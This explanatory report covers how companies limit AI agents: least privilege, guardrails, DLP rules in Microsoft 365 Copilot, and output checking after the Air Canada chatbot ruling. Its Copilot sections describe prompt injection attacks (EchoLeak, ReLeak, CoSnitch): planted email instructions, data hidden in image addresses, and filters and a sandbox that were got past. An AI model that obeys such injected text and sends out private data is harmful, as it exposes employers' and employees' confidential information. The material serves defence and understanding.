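# How enterprises limit what probabilistic AI systems can read, decide and do

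## What is being limited, and where a limit can sit

Companies now connect AI systems to their files, their customers and their production systems (the live databases and services the business runs on). Most of these AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting how text is likely to continue. Once a developer links the model to tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a command line, it can take actions over several steps. This combination of model and tools is usually called an agent. An agent can read a complaint, look up the order and pay a refund with no employee involved. It can also get any of these steps wrong, and nobody can list in advance all the cases where it will. Companies therefore restrict what the model can access and do, through file permissions, checks on its output, staff approval and fixed rules in code.

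### Why a low error rate still produces many errors

A language model is a probabilistic component, which means its output for a given input is likely but not guaranteed. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software around it usually picks one of the more likely tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can turn off the random selection, which makes the output more repeatable but no more correct. Even then, a small change in wording can change the result.

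A fault in ordinary software generally recurs on the same input, so a tester who finds it can reproduce it, fix it and confirm the fix. A thousand successful tests of a language model provide evidence about its error rate but don't guarantee that it will handle the next case correctly.

A hypothetical refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly pays 0.5% of them makes 50 wrong payments a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

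### Reading, deciding and acting

A company can limit the data a system reads, the decisions it makes and the actions it takes. An office assistant that searches the shared drives to answer a question about travel expenses is reading, and a limit on data determines whether it can search the salary spreadsheet too. A model that scores job applications is deciding, because a low score can keep a candidate from getting an interview even if the model changes no records. A limit on decisions sets how much weight the score carries and who can overrule it. An accounts agent that pays an invoice is acting, and the company may restrict the amount, the recipient, or whether the agent can pay at all.

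A limit on one capability does little to restrict another. A read-only agent cannot delete a file, but it can show the file's contents to the wrong colleague. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service. The report is the same either way, but using the outside service also discloses the records to another firm, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

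### Access, authority and the confused deputy

A system's access is what it can reach or do with its credentials and tools, while its authority is what the organisation intends to let it do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a human airline reservation agent with authority to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline withholds this list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. If the software lets the reservation agent print the list anyway, his access is wider than his authority, and the airline may not notice until he prints it.

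The same paper's remedy is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even where nobody is hostile. Two of their other principles matter as much for AI agents. The first is that the system should list what is permitted and refuse everything else by default. A mistake in such a list tends to block something useful, so someone complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and can go unnoticed for years. The second is that the system must check every access to every object, because a rule has no effect on access that bypasses it.

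Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. A conventional program's code fixes the calls it can make, so an administrator can work out from the code what permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent decides what steps to take during the task and may find only halfway through that it needs another file or tool. Narrow permissions then stop the work, while broad ones give the agent access that most of its tasks don't need.

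Least privilege is not sufficient either, because a program can misuse access it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing file.

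The compiler used its own right to access that file for the user's purpose, although the user had no such right. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for each task. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user could then give the compiler capabilities only for files the user could already write to.

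Language models have revived the problem in a form that capabilities alone do not cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A model receives its developer's instructions and any outside text in one stream, and predicts the next token from all of it, with no internal boundary between the two. This makes prompt injection possible. For example, a model asked to score a CV may follow hidden text in the CV that orders it to approve the candidate. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. He endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that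 party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the company would let a stranger use.

### Four places for a limit

A company can put a limit in the model's instructions, in a second model that judges the first, or in deterministic code, or it can have a person enforce the limit. People commonly call any of the first three a "guardrail", although they differ greatly in what they can guarantee.

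The easiest limit to set is a written instruction. The developer of the refund agent writes "never refund more than $200" into the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Instructions influence the model's behaviour and can express things that are hard to write in code, such as leniency towards a customer whose parcel arrived late. But they can't guarantee compliance, because they are only part of the text that influences the next token. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reached a similar view after interviews with 154 executives, summarised in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026). The AWS report advises companies to set security limits outside the agent, since agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

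A second model can read each proposed action and allow or block it. Unlike a fixed rule, it can take context into account. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, built such a judge. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that running a script may be harmless or destructive depending on its contents, so the judge opens the file before deciding. Cursor tested the judge on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, and on synthetic cases in which an agent read secrets or touched production data. It also repeated the tests to find unstable cases, such as an action that the judge allowed six times and blocked four times. Cursor treated these as signs of an unclear policy and tightened the wording, but the judge is still probabilistic.

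A judge, then, can only lower the error rate. If one caught nine in ten of the refund agent's wrong payments, five a day would still get through. If it also mistakenly blocked 1% of the other 9,950 requests, about 100 customers a day would be wrongly refused. The nine-in-ten rate would hold only for the kinds of case on which the company measured the judge, and a message that fools the agent may well fool a judge with similar training.

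A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code or the operating system enforces, with the same result for the same input. If the payment service rejects any refund above $200, whatever the model requests, the 50 wrong payments can cost at most $10,000 a day. Fifty customers still receive money that the company does not owe them, because the rule checks only the amount, not whether the parcel arrived.

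The $10,000 figure combines a $200 limit enforced by code with an estimate that the model will make 50 errors a day. If fraudsters found wording that raised the error rate to 5%, the possible loss would be $100,000 a day, even with the cap working. Assuming one refund per request, the cap guarantees only that 10,000 requests cannot cost more than $2 million. A second rule that halts refunds once the day's total reaches a set sum would guarantee a maximum daily loss, but it would also turn away honest customers on a busy day. Both rules hold only if every payment passes through them, and an agent that also holds a credential for the company's bank account could bypass them. Policy engines, which are programs that check each proposed action against a set of written rules, extend the same idea beyond a single number, but they also enforce badly written rules exactly as written.

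A human approver can use knowledge that nobody wrote down, and is responsible for the decision. Human approval also has a basis in older theory. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause harm. Code can guarantee that nothing happens until a person clicks "approve", but not that the person thought about it. This is a practical worry because of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. At one minute each, reviewing 10,000 refunds a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 full-time employees, which is roughly the labour that the agent was there to save. The company will probably send people only the exceptions, such as every claim above $200, and leave the smaller refunds to the agent and the cap.

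### How widely companies use these controls

The evidence on use comes mostly from surveys, several of them paid for by security vendors. In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 70% said their AI systems now decide and act without human approval in cases where a person had to sign off a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The sponsor, Illumio, sells software for containing intruders inside a network, so it benefits if readers conclude that AI needs containing. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives more results from the survey, which covered 10 markets. It reports that 69% of respondents said limiting what AI can access mattered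 more than predicting every threat, yet only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. In the past year, 24% had seen AI reach data it should not have reached, and the same share had seen an unauthorised action. The broader figure of 76% with an "issue or warning sign" is less informative because it includes cases in which AI only recommended something risky.

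Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, found similar results in a smaller survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the vendor Cequence Security. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. About a third (34.2%) checked an agent's authorisation at the moment of action, and the rest relied on methods such as standing permissions and periodic reviews. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), 31% of organisations relied mainly on written policies and employee compliance, and 23% enforced their rules at the point of action.

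People who build agents describe tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a largely fixed sequence of tasks. One team's agent could write bug reports about a live system but not change it. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they checked outputs. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% on a model acting as judge and 42% on fixed rules, with many combining methods. Fixed rules may have been the least common because work such as customer support requires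 judgements that a format check cannot make.

The two sets of findings do not necessarily conflict. Pan and colleagues drew heavily on their own professional networks and on systems that had reached deployment, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Their data are also about a year older than those from the Illumio survey, whose main finding is that companies loosened human approval during that year.

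Traffic records offer a third view. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers of its Claude models. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see what checks its customers ran elsewhere. Some form of control seems to be common, but enforcement at the moment an agent acts seems much less common.

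### Three explanations of failure

When an agent does something its owner did not want, there are three possible explanations. The control account is that a needed limit was missing, misplaced or wrongly configured. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, quoted by Lagonsin, thinks the biggest danger may be a system "never given meaningful limits in the first place". The misalignment account is that the model pursued something its users or developers did not want. The attack account is that a hostile person exploited the system, for example by prompt injection. More than one account can fit the same incident. Anthropic notes in its guidance on trustworthy agents that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool.

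## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the limits on what an assistant can read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, including Word, Outlook and Teams. Employees use it to summarise email, find documents and draft text. In February 2026 companies were paying for 15 million Copilot seats, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an article on a site for Microsoft 365 administrators. Copilot is useful because it can read so much of a company's data, and most of the limits companies place on it restrict what it can read.

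### How Copilot answers a question

Suppose an employee asks what the company agreed with a supplier about delivery dates. The language model behind Copilot learned nothing about this agreement in training. Copilot therefore looks up relevant company material and gives it to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Microsoft sets out the sequence in its documentation:

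1. The employee types the question in an app such as Word.
2. Copilot searches the company's data through Microsoft Graph, an interface to its email, chats and documents. The search covers only items that this employee has permission to open.
3. Copilot adds the text it finds to the question. Microsoft calls this "grounding".
4. Copilot sends the combined text to the language model, which writes a reply.
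5. Copilot returns the reply to the app.

The combined text in step 4 is the model's context, meaning everything it reads before it writes. The permission check happens earlier, in step 2, and is a deterministic control. A document that fails the check never reaches the model, so the model never has to judge whether the employee may see it, and clever wording cannot get the model to reveal it. But the check does not control what happens to a document once it is in the context.

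Employees can also narrow the search. Microsoft has replaced Copilot's Work and Web tabs with a switch called Work IQ. With the switch off, Copilot answers without using the employee's stored emails, files and chats, though it still reads anything the employee attaches. The switch is on by default for people with the paid add-on licence.

### Files that someone shared too widely

Copilot inherits the user's permissions, including any mistakes in them. For example, a personnel manager might share a salary spreadsheet with two colleagues through a link that works for everyone in the company, then forget to withdraw the link. This does no harm for years because nobody else knows the file exists. Then the company installs Copilot, and an employee asks what senior analysts earn. Copilot finds the spreadsheet because its contents match the question, confirms that the employee has permission to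 open it, and quotes the figures.

The permission check worked correctly. The employee's access had been wider than the company intended since the manager created the link, and the salaries had stayed private only because the file was hard to find. Conventional search could also have found the spreadsheet, but the employee would have had to guess the right keywords and open the results one by one. Copilot finds and reads the files for anyone who asks a question in plain language, and it can combine details from several documents into one answer. Microsoft warns that generating content across a company's data increases the risk of unintended exposure.

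Administrators call this problem oversharing, and it has slowed adoption. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reported a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because they feared it would expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells Microsoft 365 management software, and it measured worry about exposures rather than actual exposures.

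The direct remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft offers an assessment that checks a company's SharePoint sites, where teams keep shared files, for overshared data. Someone then has to decide who should have access to each site, which can take a long time in a large company. In the meantime, administrators can use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole sites from Copilot, as Office365ITPros recommends for sites with confidential material. Employees who need the files can still open them directly.

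### Labels and data loss prevention rules

Hiding a whole site is excessive when only a few of its files are sensitive. Companies mark individual files and emails with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", that stay attached to the item. An administrator can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that sets how Microsoft's software treats items with a given label. Companies used DLP rules before Copilot existed, for example to stop employees from emailing card numbers to outsiders. A DLP rule for Copilot can exclude every item labelled "Confidential" from its answers.

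Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) explained that a label could stop Copilot from using a protected file's content, but Copilot could still find the file through metadata such as its title. Under the DLP rule, according to Microsoft, Copilot does not read an excluded item's content but may still cite the item in a reply. A title such as "Redundancies, Leeds office" would reveal sensitive information even if Copilot never read the file.

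The rule applies in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in Copilot Chat (the general chat window), in Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and in the agents that Microsoft supplies ready-made. Microsoft's documentation, as of April 2026, lists several gaps in what it covers:

- The rule does not apply to calendar invitations.
- It ignores emails sent before 1 January 2025.
- It protects stored files only if they are in SharePoint Online or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services.
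- DLP does not scan a file that an employee uploads with a question.
- A change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

The rule also depends on someone labelling the item correctly. If the personnel manager never labelled the salary spreadsheet, a rule about confidential files would not protect it. Some kinds of encryption protect content without such a rule. Microsoft states that Copilot will not return emails encrypted with S/MIME, a common standard for secure email, and cannot open a password-protected document unless the user already has it open in the same app.

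Other DLP rules cover what employees type. Microsoft's *MC1181998* (2025), a notice to administrators, announced a rule that makes Copilot refuse any prompt containing sensitive data, such as a passport number. Microsoft's *MC1263277* (2026) added a milder rule, due to reach customers between March and June 2026, that lets Copilot answer from internal material but keeps the sensitive data out of web searches. Until July 2026, employees saw different messages depending on which rule had blocked them, and could struggle to tell why content was missing. Microsoft's *MC1441773* (2026) introduced one standard message that gives company policy as the reason.

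### How prompt injection works

Permissions and labels determine which company data can enter the model's context, but they do little to keep out text from outside the company. Copilot's search covers the employee's mailbox, and anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to it by sending an email.

The model may follow an instruction in a stranger's email because it is trained to follow instructions and receives retrieved text in the same stream as its developer's instructions. Developers can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. This makes the attack harder but still possible, because the markers and the warning are also just text in that stream.

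A user who types such text into the chat is attempting direct prompt injection. This gains the user little extra data from an assistant like Copilot, which can read only what that user may already open. Indirect prompt injection is more serious for a company, because the attacker leaves the text where the system will later read it while working with another person's permissions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites an early demonstration in 2023, when Greshake and colleagues used hidden text on a web page to override a chatbot's rules.

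Filtering out the hostile text is difficult because ordinary language does not separate instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this because database commands have a fixed grammar and the site can pass the visitor's words separately, as data that the database will never execute. In ordinary language, a sentence such as "Please send me the figures by Friday" is an instruction, but it could also appear in an innocent email.

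Detecting prompt injection depends on what the text means, so developers usually use another model as the filter. Suppose the filter catches 99% of hostile emails, and an attacker sends 100 differently worded versions of one. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634).

An attacker can use hostile instructions to steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and applied the term to EchoLeak on the day that researchers published the attack (Willison, 2025). The first two elements are hard to remove, because an assistant that answers questions about an employee's work needs the private data and is much less useful if it ignores all mail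 from customers and suppliers. The way out is therefore the easiest element to restrict, and Microsoft had placed two of its defences there.

### EchoLeak: an outsider's email and a way out

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from Aim's description. The attacker has no account at the victim's company and can only send an email. The email contains instructions for Copilot written to look like normal business correspondence.

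After the email arrives, the employee asks Copilot a work question. Copilot's search picks up the email as relevant and adds the attacker's text to the context beside internal documents. The model follows the attacker's instructions and writes a reply that includes an image, with private data hidden in the image's web address. The employee's app loads the image automatically, as many apps do, and the request sends the data to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee only has to use Copilot as usual and does not have to open the email.

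Aim's researchers got past all three of Microsoft's defences along this path. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, screened incoming material for prompt injection. It missed the email because the wording seemed to address the human recipient. An output filter removed external links from Copilot's replies, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link and let an alternative format through. The last defence was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the employee's browser could load images. The list excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request. The service became a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, using its own permission for the attacker's purpose.

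Of these defences, only the classifier was probabilistic. The link filter and the list of sites were deterministic and applied their rules as written, but their designers had not allowed for the second link format or for a trusted service that would relay requests to untrusted ones. Copilot's permission check also worked, and Copilot retrieved only what the employee could open. This did not prevent the leak because the check covers only the rights of the person asking, and the data was going to someone else.

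Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules based on provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from, and a strict separation between external mail and internal documents. The marks they suggest for external text still work only if the model respects them. Other designs, such as CaMeL, enforce the separation outside the model.

#### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft deployed its main fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the attack on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and the alternative link format from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to keep external communications out of Copilot in some contexts. Removing links and images blocks the route Aim found, but the model still cannot reliably distinguish an outsider's instruction from a legitimate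 one.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that Microsoft had found no evidence of attackers using the flaw against customers. Microsoft runs the service, and customers would have had trouble checking its claim because the outgoing request went to a legitimate Microsoft address. Still, the only documented leaks are those in the researchers' own tests.

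Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw, which a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the victim had to click the link for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had a version of the attack that needed no click.

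*Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the victim company's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no sign of a campaign against real users.

### CW1226324: a DLP rule that did not work

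In January 2026 some of Copilot's protections failed with no attacker involved. On 21 January customers began to report that Copilot Chat was summarising email with a confidential label, despite DLP rules meant to exclude it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service alert CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, and it expected to finish by the 24th.

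Microsoft said the error did not give "anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). This is accurate about permissions, since users saw summaries only of emails they could have opened themselves. But the companies had written their rules to control which material an AI system may process. An employee who pasted a summary into a new document could have spread confidential content without its label. The error also weakened a protection against attacks like EchoLeak. Injected instructions cannot extract an email that never enters the assistant's context, but for those weeks the DLP rule did not keep labelled emails in the two folders out of it.

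EchoLeak and CW1226324 exposed data for nearly opposite reasons. In EchoLeak, the permission check worked correctly every time, but data could still leave because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text and the outbound filters had gaps. In CW1226324, there was no attack, and ordinary code gave the model text that the rule excluded. The model summarised that text as it normally would, so a more reliable model would have produced the same summaries.

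A deterministic control also repeats its mistakes. While the error lasted, it could affect any labelled message in the two folders at an affected company, whereas a filter that is right 99% of the time would have stopped most of them. But a repeatable fault is easy to find if someone looks. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with a confidential label and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The same test in January would have revealed the fault, and the article points out that Sent Items was an obvious folder for Microsoft to check before release. No single test can do the same for prompt injection, because nobody can try every possible wording.

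The fault may also have gone unnoticed for some time before 21 January. Office365ITPros asked whether it had been there from the start or a later change had introduced it. A DLP rule for Copilot is a prohibition added on top of broad permissions, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that mistakes in prohibitions tend to stay hidden. An employee who receives a helpful summary has little reason to complain. Underhill advises companies to test for themselves how Copilot handles confidential content in email and documents.

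### Leaks and new controls since mid-2026

Researchers have continued to find ways to get data out of Copilot. In June 2026, *SearchLeak*, by Taler (2026) of the data security company Varonis, described a series of flaws that let an attacker steal emails, meeting details and login codes if the victim clicked once. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious web addresses and planted false entries in the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft has patched CoSnitch.

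The closest successor to EchoLeak appeared on 3 December. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak and now works for the network security company Cato. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains how they differ. All three begin with an email that the victim never opens, and all three got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, but each sends the data out by a different route:

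| Route out | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the data | 15 November |
| Files that Copilot creates | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot runs | The code escaped the network restrictions on its sandbox (an isolated environment) and sent the data directly | 17 September |

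The image route closely resembles EchoLeak, but uses Bing where EchoLeak used the Teams service. The other two depend on Copilot's abilities to write files and run code, which Microsoft added to make it more useful. Each new ability is a possible way for data to get out, and designers have to find and close the gaps in each one separately. Cato knows of no customer affected by any of the three attacks. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in its verdict that "too little progress has been made", but the return of the same method after 18 months supports that verdict.

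Microsoft's most relevant new control keeps untrusted text away from Copilot. *MC1301714* (2026) announced this data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which stops Copilot from using email from outside the company. Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested it with a message from Google. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not see it. The rule checks the sender's domain, not the meaning of the message, so rewording an attack does not get around it.

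The rule stops Copilot from helping with correspondence from customers and suppliers. It also applies to old messages, so the same question can get a different answer once the rule is on. Sister companies count as outsiders if they have separate Microsoft 365 accounts. Office365ITPros suggest limiting the rule to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives. Some outside text would still reach Copilot, because employees save documents from suppliers in SharePoint, and Copilot treats files there as trusted internal data. The rule has been in public preview since June 2026 and is off by default. In November Microsoft postponed its general release from January to June 2027.

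## Air Canada's chatbot and the checking of answers against company rules

Controls like those in Copilot determine what a model can read, but the model can still give a wrong answer from the right material. If it gives that answer to a customer, the company may have to pay for the mistake. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149).

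### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it would not consider requests made after the trip.

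Moffatt booked two one-way flights, leaving on 12 November and returning on 18 November, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page and did not agree to a refund.

### Why the airline had to pay

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five.

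Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them.

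Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, and its own figures give damages of C$670.88.)

The case is legally minor. The law firm Lerners notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. The legal academic Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees it as a small extension of existing law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model. The type of software would not have changed the result, because Rivers held that a company is equally responsible for a static page and a chatbot.

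Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care, which does not require perfection. A company that checks its chatbot's answers might therefore have a defence that Air Canada lacked, though he did not have to decide how much checking would be enough. Separate laws limit automated decisions about people, such as credit scoring.

### Checking format, values and sources

The simplest check is a fixed output format. The developer tells the model to return its answer as named fields, and ordinary code rejects any answer with a missing field or the wrong type of content. Air Canada's chatbot might have returned these fields:

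- Fare type: bereavement
- Time of request: after travel
- Deadline in days: 90

The code would reject "a few months" as a deadline because it is not a number. But it would accept 90, and the whole answer above, because a format check does not test whether an answer is true.

A list of permitted values is stricter. If the only permitted time of request were "before travel", the code would have rejected the chatbot's answer. But an airline that also refunds cancelled flights may need to accept those requests after the travel date. Its list would then include both times, and the chatbot's answer would pass because each value is permitted on its own, even though the combination is wrong.

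To catch such errors, the company can retrieve the relevant policy page and check whether it supports the answer. This could have caught Air Canada's error, since the correct page was one click away. An answer can express a rule in many wordings, so companies usually give the comparison to a language model, which makes this check probabilistic, unlike the deterministic checks of format and values. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes this method, known as policy-as-prompt, as the dominant way to apply a written policy with a model as judge.

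A model can also misjudge how several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a park with a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and discounted credits towards admission. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in. It is, because buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models approved the answer "no", because the ordinary senior price is $35.75. They had dismissed the credits, which cap the senior discount at a lower rate.

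### Testing an answer with logic

An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, built a system that can find such a case. AWS sells it as Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a policy document and rewrites it as variables and logical rules. The company's staff can then review, test and correct them.
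2. When a chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the customer's circumstances) and a claim about what follows from them.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the translations. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three agree in meaning.
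4. The solver tests the claim against the company's rules.

For Air Canada, the variables could be *travel completed* and *refund available*, each either true or false. The company would encode its requirement that customers apply before completing their travel as:

*travel completed* → not *refund available*

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". The chatbot told customers who had already travelled that they could apply within 90 days. In logical form, the premises are that *travel completed* is true and that the ticket was issued no more than 90 days ago. The claim is that *refund available* is true. The solver derives from the rule and the premises that *refund available* is false. This contradicts the claim, so the verdict is "Invalid". The 90-day premise doesn't change the verdict because the rule has no exception for recent tickets.

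The verdict is "Valid" only if the rules and premises together force the claim to be true. If they leave open whether the claim is true or false, the verdict is "Satisfiable". The chatbot's statement about people who still needed to travel would get this verdict, because the rule above excludes late requests but does not grant early ones. The company would also have to encode its conditions for granting the fare.

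Encoding a rule can also expose ambiguities. Moffatt applied after the outward flight but a day before the return. The application was on time for both flights if "travel" means the whole trip, but only for the return if it means each flight. The tribunal did not discuss this ambiguity, but whoever encodes the rule has to choose one meaning. An and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Ryanair's refund policy, which offered a possible refund after a five-hour delay without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it.

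AWS explains in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that the system returns its findings but does not block anything itself. The customer's own software must decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask for more information.

### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), without defining the term. In June 2026, AWS repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), describing it as accuracy "in detecting correct responses".

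The closest published measure is soundness, which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The system wrongly approved ten answers, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

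A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report how many correct answers each method approved:

| Check | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
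| Three model judges that agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| RefChecker, a comparison with the source | 24.6% | 76.0% |
| MiniCheck, a comparison with the source | 34.9% | 84.4% |

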